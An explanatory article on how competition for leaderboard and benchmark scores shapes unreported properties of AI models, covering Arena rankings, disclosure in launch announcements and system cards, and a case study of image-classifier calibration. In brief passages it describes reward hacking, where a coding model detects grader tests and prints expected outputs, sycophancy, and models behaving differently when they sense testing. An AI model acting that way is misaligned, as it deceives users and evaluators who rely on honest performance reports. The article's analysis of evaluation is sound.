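# What competition on a single leaderboard score does to the unreported properties of AI models

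## How a single published score comes to shape AI models

An AI benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. The headline score is the single number that a leaderboard uses to rank a model or that the model's developer uses to advertise it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compete for the top places on a handful of leaderboards.

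No score covers everything that matters about a model. The percentage of questions a model answers correctly does not show how sure it sounded when it was wrong, or whether it could have admitted it did not know. Competition on the score may change these properties too, for better or worse, without anyone intending it.

### From answers to a rank

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) lists the parts of a benchmark: the questions, the answer key, a rule for matching answers to the key, and a procedure that combines the results for each question into one score. The last step discards much information. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one gives false answers and the other replies "I don't know". If the score is the share of correct answers, both get 60%. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*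 (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, notes that researchers generally regard the models with the best scores on a benchmark as the state of the art.

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by users' votes rather than against an answer key. A user types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. In the week to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table with 1526 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1522, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on AI rankings from the Chinese finance site 金融界. Under the usual Elo formula, a 4-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of the votes between the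 two models. This difference is within the margin of error, so the models are tied, and Arena publishes both the margins and the resulting ties. The Chinese site nevertheless reported in its headline that Carbon had taken first place.

Two months earlier, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a similar report from a technology site, had reproduced the overall table. The table listed each model's rank, maker, score, number of votes, price and context length (how much text the model can take in at once), but not how often it states falsehoods.

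Other headline scores combine several tests. Artificial Analysis' comparison site, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, shows one called the Intelligence Index beside charts of speed and cost per task. In September 2026 the company replaced one of the index's tests and upgraded another, so the same name can refer to a different mix of tests from one version to the next.

### Why rank is worth money

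Truong and colleagues say that topping a leaderboard brings attention and investment. Eriksson and colleagues cite research on how companies use benchmark results in marketing to attract customers and investors. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

Measuring AI models has become a business. Arena sells developers and other companies detailed analyses of how its users judge their models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million eight months after the service launched. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts Arena's valuation at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. These sums indicate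 what firms will pay for evaluation, but not how many sales a higher rank brings.

Theorists have modelled the reward for ranking well in different ways. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a producer gains a fixed amount for having the top-ranked model on a leaderboard and nothing for second place. There can be many leaderboards, each covering the models that some buyers would consider, such as those whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. A producer then has a reason to enter a model that could never win overall but might win its group. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, instead let the gain grow smoothly. A developer's payoff is the probability that its model beats a rival's, averaged over all rivals and weighted across categories such as coding and mathematics, minus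 the cost of its investment.

### The points at which a score decides what survives

Selection means keeping some variants of a model and discarding others according to their scores, and a publicly released model has usually been through several rounds of it. In the earliest rounds, developers choose training data and methods. They can train small trial models on different mixtures of text, test them all and keep the mixture that scores best. During the main training run, they save copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints, and can again carry forward the one with the best results. Benchmarks suit this use because they are inexpensive and quick to run, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers may run them regularly throughout development. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much weight the leading companies give to public benchmarks at these stages, compared with their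 own private tests.

There is more evidence about how companies choose among finished candidates shortly before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified an undisclosed policy under which Arena let a small group of preferred companies test many variants privately and then release only the best performer. Choosing the highest of many scores partly selects for luck. If ten identical variants are each measured with a 95% margin of ±5 points, the best result will be, on average, about 4 points above their true level, which is the whole gap between the two Gemini models in November. This selection raises the published score without changing anything else about the model.

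Buyers make the final choice among companies, and they evidently care about things that the scores don't measure. Raman and colleagues matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the tokens (the word fragments that companies use to bill for text). That range is wide, since a leader with a 150-point advantage would win about seven votes in ten. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also found a loose connection between benchmark scores and use. People used models near the top of the benchmarks for programming, but much weaker models dominated role-play and translation. Models with downloadable weights cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet their share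 of tokens stayed below 30%.

A very small interview study points the same way. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough filter. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The information they most wanted added was cost, followed by failure rates and hallucination figures. People who buy for companies may behave differently. An average rank can also be a poor guide for an individual user. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 53% of users would do better with a model other than the one that best suits the average user.

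Developers improve most where they trail. Raman and colleagues followed new releases from 12 developers in eight Arena categories and found that where the gap to the best rival was 10 points larger, the next improvement was 4.8 points larger. Companies have a reason to work on weak scores, but gains may also come more easily where a model is weak, and Raman and colleagues state that their results do not establish evaluation as the cause.

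### Choosing a variant and training towards the score

A developer who picks the highest scorer from a set of existing model variants creates nothing new. That choice changes an unscored property only if the variants differ in it and the difference is correlated with the score. If the highest scorer among ten variants is also the most overconfident, the developer gets the overconfidence too. Breeders use the term "correlated response" for a change in one trait that comes from selecting on another trait associated with it.

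Training towards the score is a stronger intervention. In post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behaviour with examples and rewards. If the rewards follow the benchmark or something close to it, thousands of small adjustments can produce behaviour that no earlier variant showed. Truong and colleagues liken this to strategic classification, a problem from economic theory in which people judged by an algorithm spend effort or money to change their own features and get a better result. Some of these changes are real improvements and others are gaming, and the score alone does not show which.

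In the extreme case, a model has been trained on the test questions themselves. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried OpenAI's GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Eriksson and colleagues recount that it regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because training data include much of the public internet. In practice developers both train models and choose among them, and it is seldom possible to tell from a finished model which of the two gave it a particular trait.

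### What a score can leave out

A property is unscored if it does not affect the headline score. Price is unscored on Arena, for example, although the table lists it. A property is unreported if the developer publishes no measurement of it, whether or not it has made one. The overlap between a model's training data and the test questions is commonly unreported. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study in which reports for only 9 of 30 models gave this overlap. A property is unmeasured if nobody has tested for it. A model's hidden dependence on an irrelevant clue can go unmeasured for years, since a tester must first suspect the clue. A property's label can change. With its funding round in October 2026, for example, Arena released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI deviates from human values in real use.

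Calibration, abstention and hallucination are among the properties and behaviours that recur in the debate about what scores omit. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A hallucination is a plausible false statement made with confidence. A model can hallucinate less by abstaining more, so a figure for either is hard to interpret without the other.

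Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as when a chatbot praises a business plan with an obvious flaw. Reward hacking means satisfying the grader of a task without doing the task as intended. A coding model does this when it writes a program that recognises the grader's test cases and prints the expected results without computing them.

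### Three possible outcomes

As a model's headline score climbs, a property that the score doesn't measure can fall, rise or drift. It can fall if the changes that raise the score also damage the property, or if work on the score takes time and computing power away from it. It can rise if the same changes improve both. For example, a model that knows more facts will answer more questions correctly and have fewer occasions to make up an answer. The property drifts if it has no lasting connection with the score, and it then either stays the same or changes as developers alter other things.

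In the competition model of Raman and colleagues, a category that evaluators give zero weight can improve, worsen or stay the same. Developers don't invest in it to raise their rank, because doing so brings them no gain. Investment in another capability may still affect it, but the general form of the model doesn't determine the size or direction of that side effect. Outside the model, developers also have reasons unrelated to rank to care about unscored properties, including law, reputation and customer complaints.

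Whether a property has fallen also depends on what the model is compared with. A new model may hallucinate less than its predecessor but more than it would have if its developer had not trained it for the leaderboard. Comparing successive published models shows only how the property changed from one release to the next. To isolate the effect of the score, someone has to train or select otherwise similar models with and without using it.

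### Which cases come to light

Eriksson and colleagues describe a medical imaging case from 2019 work by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A model that classified X-ray images seemed to have medical skill because it detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy. It turned out to be detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers removed the images with drains from the data, performance dropped by over 20%.

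A change in an unscored property becomes known only if someone decides to measure that property, so the known cases are not a random sample. Outside researchers tend to look where they suspect a fault, and a fault makes a more interesting paper than a property that stayed the same, so their work probably over-represents falls. Developers choose which of their own results to publish, which favours rises, and neither group has much reason to report drift.

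Eriksson and colleagues reviewed studies whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks and left out papers that only introduced or applied one. That was sensible for a survey of criticism, but such a sample can't show what share of benchmarks does harm. One well-documented case can establish that an outcome occurs and sometimes how, but measuring how often it occurs requires studies that fix their list of models and properties before anyone has seen the results.

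## Which results developers publish and which they leave out

When a company releases a leading language model, it usually publishes a launch announcement and a system card. The announcement is a web page that presents the model to customers and the press, typically with a table of benchmark scores. The system card is a much longer account of how the company tested the model, including for safety. Critics sometimes complain that nobody reports safety or honesty, and whether they are right depends largely on which document they mean.

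### What launch announcements highlight

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese organisations. The announcements of 112 models mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

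Most of these tests (146, or 63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one model's announcement. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

Companies therefore compete on many headline scores, and a developer can choose which to show. Some of the variety arises because the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests. But Baack and colleagues also counted 36 benchmarks that a company had wholly or partly created and then used to report its own model's results. Companies also differ in what they say a benchmark measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of coding. Others presented it as a test of reasoning,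 and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Finding errors in a test seems to do little to deter developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report.

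Beneath the variety there is a common core. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by combining the number of developers that used each one with the number of models. The 15 most popular fall into five groups:

| What the benchmark mainly tests | Benchmarks in the top 15 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025, MATH |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU, MMMU, Humanity's Last Exam |
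| Programming | LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA |
| Following instructions | IF-Eval |

Mathematics also appears in the second group, where it accounts for 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 11% of those in MMLU-Pro. Baack and colleagues label ten of the 15 benchmarks as tests of mathematics, but they apply the label generously. They give it to GPQA Diamond, although by their own breakdown its questions cover only chemistry, physics and biology.

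The top 15 includes one factuality test, SimpleQA, and no safety tests. The full list of 231 includes 11 factuality tests. Baack and colleagues write that "not a single benchmark" in their data addresses bias, harm or safety. They give prompt injection as an example, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Two health benchmarks in their own classification may be a small exception, since they assess whether answers are accurate and safe.

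Competing on many headline scores does little to improve a property that affects none of them. For example, a developer competing on 14 tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following has no more reason to make its model admit ignorance than a developer competing on one. SimpleQA could give developers a reason to do so, depending on how they score it.

Baack and colleagues left out system cards because they wanted to know how companies advertise models to the general public. Their figures therefore can't show that developers withhold safety results.

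### What longer reports and outside studies cover

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models, including system cards, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They graded how much detail each gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of those who label data and moderate content. A grade of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

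That gap exaggerates how much more diligent outside evaluators were than developers. Reuel and colleagues included developers' reports regardless of what they contained, but they found the outside work largely by searching for papers and leaderboards on each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias.

Changes over time in the developers' own reports are more informative. The average grade for reporting on environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, but individual companies show the same trend. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but the evidence for it is weaker. The average grade fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

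The seven subjects don't include calibration, honesty or reward hacking. Reuel and colleagues also excluded safety tests that developers arranged with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, because those tests cover other risks. A company can therefore publish a lot about safety and still score low. Anthropic averaged 0.51, partly because it scored zero for environmental impact and for moderation labour.

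Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists the benchmarks on which the developers of seven well-known models had reported results. It covers nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which include tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Of the 63 model-benchmark pairs in each group, developers had reported results for 36 in capability and five in responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

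An empty cell means only that the developer published no result on that test. The developer may have examined the same property in another way, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that the leading companies run their own safety evaluations. But these companies rarely publish results on the same tests as their competitors, so the results are hard to compare.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures openness more broadly, grading companies on 100 items of information they could disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had made several criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score of 14, while IBM scored 95.

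Only 30% of the companies that Stanford CRFM approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The index covers training data, usage and much else, so a company's score can fall even if it publishes as many safety results as before.

Companies may also be disclosing more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which follows 13 organisations, describes uneven progress in public documentation. It adds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information that companies share privately.

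### A launch table and its system card

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 shows how a company can divide its results between the two documents. The software company Vellum reviewed each row of the launch table. The first row reported scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a scientific investigation on a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, compared with 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.7% for Anthropic's own Fable 5. The standard errors were about 4 points, so the lead is too large to be due to chance.

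The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model compares its safety results with those of the company's earlier models. It describes the results as "mixed" compared with Claude Mythos 5 on a standard set of tests covering prohibited requests, users' wellbeing and bias. Mythos is Anthropic's name for the version with looser safeguards, which it offers to vetted users. The summary also compares the model's hacking ability with that of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.

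Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour to "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A company that published only flattering results would have left out both the mixed safety scores and the higher risk estimate.

Between the two generations, the science score more than doubled, while some safety results improved and others worsened. This is consistent with drift, but two successive releases can't show whether the headline scores affected safety.

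Other Anthropic launches of 2026 followed a similar pattern. *The missing column*, by the blogger fargento, examines the announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. Its main table compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding and agent tasks, while a chart of alignment results further down the page included only Anthropic's models. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, it described the model as state of the art on nearly every capability benchmark it had tried. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the published comparisons included a coding test on which Fable 5 scored 80.3%, GPT-5.5 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2%.

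Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), begins with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and covers safety and alignment after performance and science. Press coverage can narrow the emphasis further. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared within an hour of the launch, under a headline about record benchmark scores and a 20% price cut.

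The system card for the same model reports on far more properties. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its sections, including those on honesty, reward hacking during training, impossible tasks, prompt injection and tests by the UK's AISI. In one exercise, teams of scientists used the model to work on biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also reported that the model was "poorly calibrated" about how novel its ideas were in this exercise, but readers had to look for this unfavourable finding in the discussion of biological threats.

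These launches report on safety and honesty, although they don't score them. Environmental impact and moderation labour come much closer to going unreported, since Anthropic has zeros for them in the sample that Reuel and colleagues collected up to October 2025. All these launches come from one company, and others may divide their results differently.

According to fargento, no standard alignment score covered Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing between Claude and a rival could compare their coding scores, but the alignment chart only compared Claude models with one another. Outside testers supply some of the missing comparisons, notably on hallucination, for which Stanford HAI reproduces one outside company's results for 26 models.

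### Why safety results stay outside the comparison

Developers have many safety tests to choose from. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks were from 2023, and researchers released another 15 datasets in the first two months of 2024.

Developers may leave out some results because the properties are hard to reduce to a common score. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. This explanation works less well for jailbreaks and for requests that any model should refuse, because testers can present these to every model in much the same form. Developers still vary in whether and how they report those results.

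Commercial incentives probably play a part too. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that social impact evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the history of environmental reporting. Developers used to publish environmental figures and then largely stopped, so difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation.

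Concern for reputation can also encourage disclosure. Developers and outsiders covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject, and interviewees attributed this to companies' fear of embarrassment. Offensive output is easy to recognise and quickly becomes a public problem for the company, whereas bias is harder to identify. One interviewee said that companies played down bias in the current political climate.

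Fargento suggests that companies may be waiting for one another to publish alignment scores. The first to put one in its main table would be hurt by a bad score, while its competitors reported none. He would like companies to publish even a crude score, so that developers start asking about it and researchers try to improve it.

He also recognises a serious objection, which is that a model tuned to an alignment benchmark may look safe when it isn't, whereas one tuned to a coding benchmark just codes less well than advertised. He answers that the present arrangement is no better protected against gaming, since readers have to trust each company's private measurements, while many outsiders could check a public test. This answer is persuasive for tests that outsiders can rerun with fresh questions, but weaker for behaviour that a model shows only when it has no sign that it is being tested.

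## Image classification: what the race for accuracy did to calibration

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "teapot". During the 2010s, research groups competed to build the most accurate classifier, especially on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Few groups reported how well calibrated their classifiers were. Other researchers have since measured calibration in classifiers from successive stages of the competition, providing a record of an unscored property over many years.

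### A contest scored on errors alone

Entrants in the ImageNet challenge could name up to five categories for each image. The organisers ranked them by top-5 error, the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong. At first they also calculated one measure that allowed only a single guess and another that considered how closely a wrong guess was related to the right category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that all three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error, the simplest. One competing team's paper, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), describes top-5 error as the main criterion.

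All three measures depended only on which categories a classifier named, so their agreement was not evidence about calibration. A neural network also produces a confidence in its answer. It computes a number called a logit for each category, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. All three measures gave a correct answer the same credit at 51% confidence as at 99%. The difference can matter a great deal in practice, for example when a hospital sends only the low-confidence images to a doctor.

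### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. The following example uses 100 predictions and three bins:

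| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | 10 | 30% | 4 (40%) | 10 points | 1 point |
| 33 to 67% | 30 | 60% | 15 (50%) | 10 points | 3 points |
| 67 to 100% | 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points | 9 points |

The ECE is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13%. The model's average confidence is 78% and it is right 67% of the time, a difference of 11 points. The ECE is higher because the model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors do not cancel out in the formula.

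A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but an investor can't tell which predictions to ignore. The other is right 40% of the time, and reports 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 40%, yet an investor who acted only on the 60% predictions would never make a mistake.

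### More accurate and more overconfident

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. The paper compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with several recent designs, including the 110-layer ResNet. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 categories. The last column shows the ECE after temperature scaling, a simple fix for poor calibration.

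| Network | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 28.0% | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| ResNet | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| ResNet with stochastic depth | 24.9% | 12.7% | 1.0% |

The newer networks made far fewer errors than LeNet, but their expected calibration error was two to three times as high. The ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy. But among the four newer networks, the two most accurate were better calibrated than the other two, so even these data don't show calibration steadily worsening as accuracy rises.

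The historical claim also rests on few older networks. Guo and colleagues tested only one, LeNet, and otherwise relied on a 2005 study of tasks with two categories. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories, LeNet had an ECE of 3.0%, and the newer networks had ECEs from 3.3% to 4.6%. On ImageNet, two newer networks had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%, but the paper tested no older network for comparison.

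### Why the networks became overconfident

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 90% and 0.010 when it is 99%, so a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. A larger network can do more of this, and its high confidence carries over to new images, on which it still makes many errors.

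Guo and colleagues tracked this process while training a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Midway through training, the loss on test images began to rise, which indicates that the predicted probabilities were getting worse. Meanwhile, the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the fewest errors will therefore tend to get a more overconfident network than one who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

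They also varied the design of the networks. Adding layers to a ResNet or widening its layers raised its ECE substantially, although both changes can reduce classification error. Batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, improved calibration, and kept improving it as the researchers strengthened the penalty beyond the level that gave the best accuracy. Someone who tuned weight decay for accuracy alone would therefore have set it too low for the best calibration. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

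Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, but their experiments, which changed one feature at a time, are fairly good evidence that these features worsened calibration in the networks they tested. Developers had adopted such features largely because they made accurate networks possible, so the worse calibration is plausibly a correlated response.

### A repair with one number

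Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by the same number, T, before softmax converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit for category k and pₖ is the resulting probability. Suppose the logits for three categories are 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, which leaves the network unchanged, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 2, they become 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident network, and one below 1 raises the confidence of an underconfident network. Neither changes the order of the categories, so accuracy stays the same.

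To find T, a developer takes labelled images that the network has not trained on and chooses the value that gives the lowest loss on them. Guo and colleagues found that this took a fraction of a second. The adjustment reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, which was lower than LeNet's after the same adjustment. The ECE of the two ImageNet networks fell to 1.9% and 2.0%. A much more flexible method, with thousands of adjustable numbers, fitted the small set of images too closely and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%.

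Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, and its success suggests that most of the damage was uniform overconfidence and that the networks still had the information needed for good calibration. The method can't change a classifier's answers, so it had no effect on an entrant's accuracy score, and the competition gave nobody a reason to try it.

### The next generation breaks the pattern

Results from later, more accurate classifiers suggest that competition on accuracy does not generally harm calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, even before any recalibration. Two of these, Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters that LeNet and ResNet rely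 on. Both had lower error and lower ECE than the ImageNet networks from 2017, although their designers had focused on accuracy.

Minderer and some of his co-authors had helped to develop ViT, but an independent group, Galil and colleagues, later compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and also found that the best calibrated were ViTs. Other ViTs, trained with different recipes, were much less well calibrated, which weakens the suggestion by Minderer and colleagues that architecture was a major cause of the improvement.

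Within most families, the more accurate models were still less well calibrated. The larger of two ViTs misclassified 11.8% of images and had an ECE of 1.7%, while the smaller misclassified 19.4% and had an ECE of 1.0%. Longer training on the initial, general set of images had a similar effect, cutting one network's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raising its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. A developer could therefore lose some calibration by enlarging a model or training it for longer, but could improve both accuracy and calibration by switching to a better family.

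Minderer and colleagues also examined whether such losses matter by considering a user who can refer doubtful images to a human at a fixed cost and who pays more for each misclassified image. When they compared two models, the more accurate one cost the user less than the better-calibrated one unless the user referred more than about 70% of the images. That result depends on the cost structure and on calibration differences being as small as the ones they found.

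### What larger samples show

Measured trends depend partly on the number of bins. In one model family, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models had higher ECE with some bin counts and lower ECE with others. This happens because small bins have more random error. If a perfectly calibrated model is right half the time in a bin of 25 images, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 8 points, compared with about 3.5 points at 95% accuracy. Using many small bins therefore makes less accurate models look worse calibrated than they are.

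Published classifiers are also a biased sample, because researchers seldom publish designs that perform badly. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this bias by using an existing collection of small networks that covered every design within set limits. They compared 39,234 designs, each trained on three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and calibration showed no clear relationship across one large group of designs, but among those with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate networks were better calibrated. On a reduced version of ImageNet, by contrast, widening the networks raised ECE from 3% to 8%.

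Galil and colleagues also found almost no overall correlation between accuracy and ECE in their 523 classifiers, but strong correlations within individual families. Calibration improved with accuracy in some families and got worse in others. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in calibration, a problem known as underspecification.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

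*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet and found that calibration had worsened again. This time the newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while a ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%.

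Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes. One candidate is label smoothing, a training method that can improve accuracy. It trains the network to give the correct category a probability of, say, 90%, and to spread the remaining 10% evenly over all categories. Minderer and colleagues had already shown in controlled experiments that label smoothing lowers confidence. The only strongly underconfident family in their study was also the only one trained with it. The same method can help networks that start out overconfident. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that it reduced both overconfidence and calibration error in two ImageNet networks.

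The pattern also varied with the subject matter. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, the type of model that includes ViT.

Developers consistently pursued accuracy, but the methods that won affected calibration differently. Deep networks with little weight decay were overconfident, the best vision transformers were well calibrated, and some later networks were underconfident. Nobody could have predicted this sequence just from knowing that developers were competing on accuracy. The studies compare successive generations of models or vary particular methods, so they can't show how calibration would have developed without the competition.

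### Where the repair stops working

Temperature scaling remains effective when the new images resemble those used to choose T. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team in which temperature scaling cut ECE by 85% to 95% in every network they tested on images of cervical cells. Galil and colleagues found that it sometimes increased ECE even when the images were similar, because the value of T that gives the lowest loss doesn't always give the lowest ECE.

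Temperature scaling is less reliable when the images change. Hekler and colleagues chose the temperature T on ordinary photographs, then tested the networks on versions degraded by fog, blur and other effects. At the two highest levels of degradation, temperature scaling raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 1.8 and 3.4 points. EVA had been underconfident on clear photographs, so scaling raised its confidence, which was then too high for its lower accuracy on the degraded ones.

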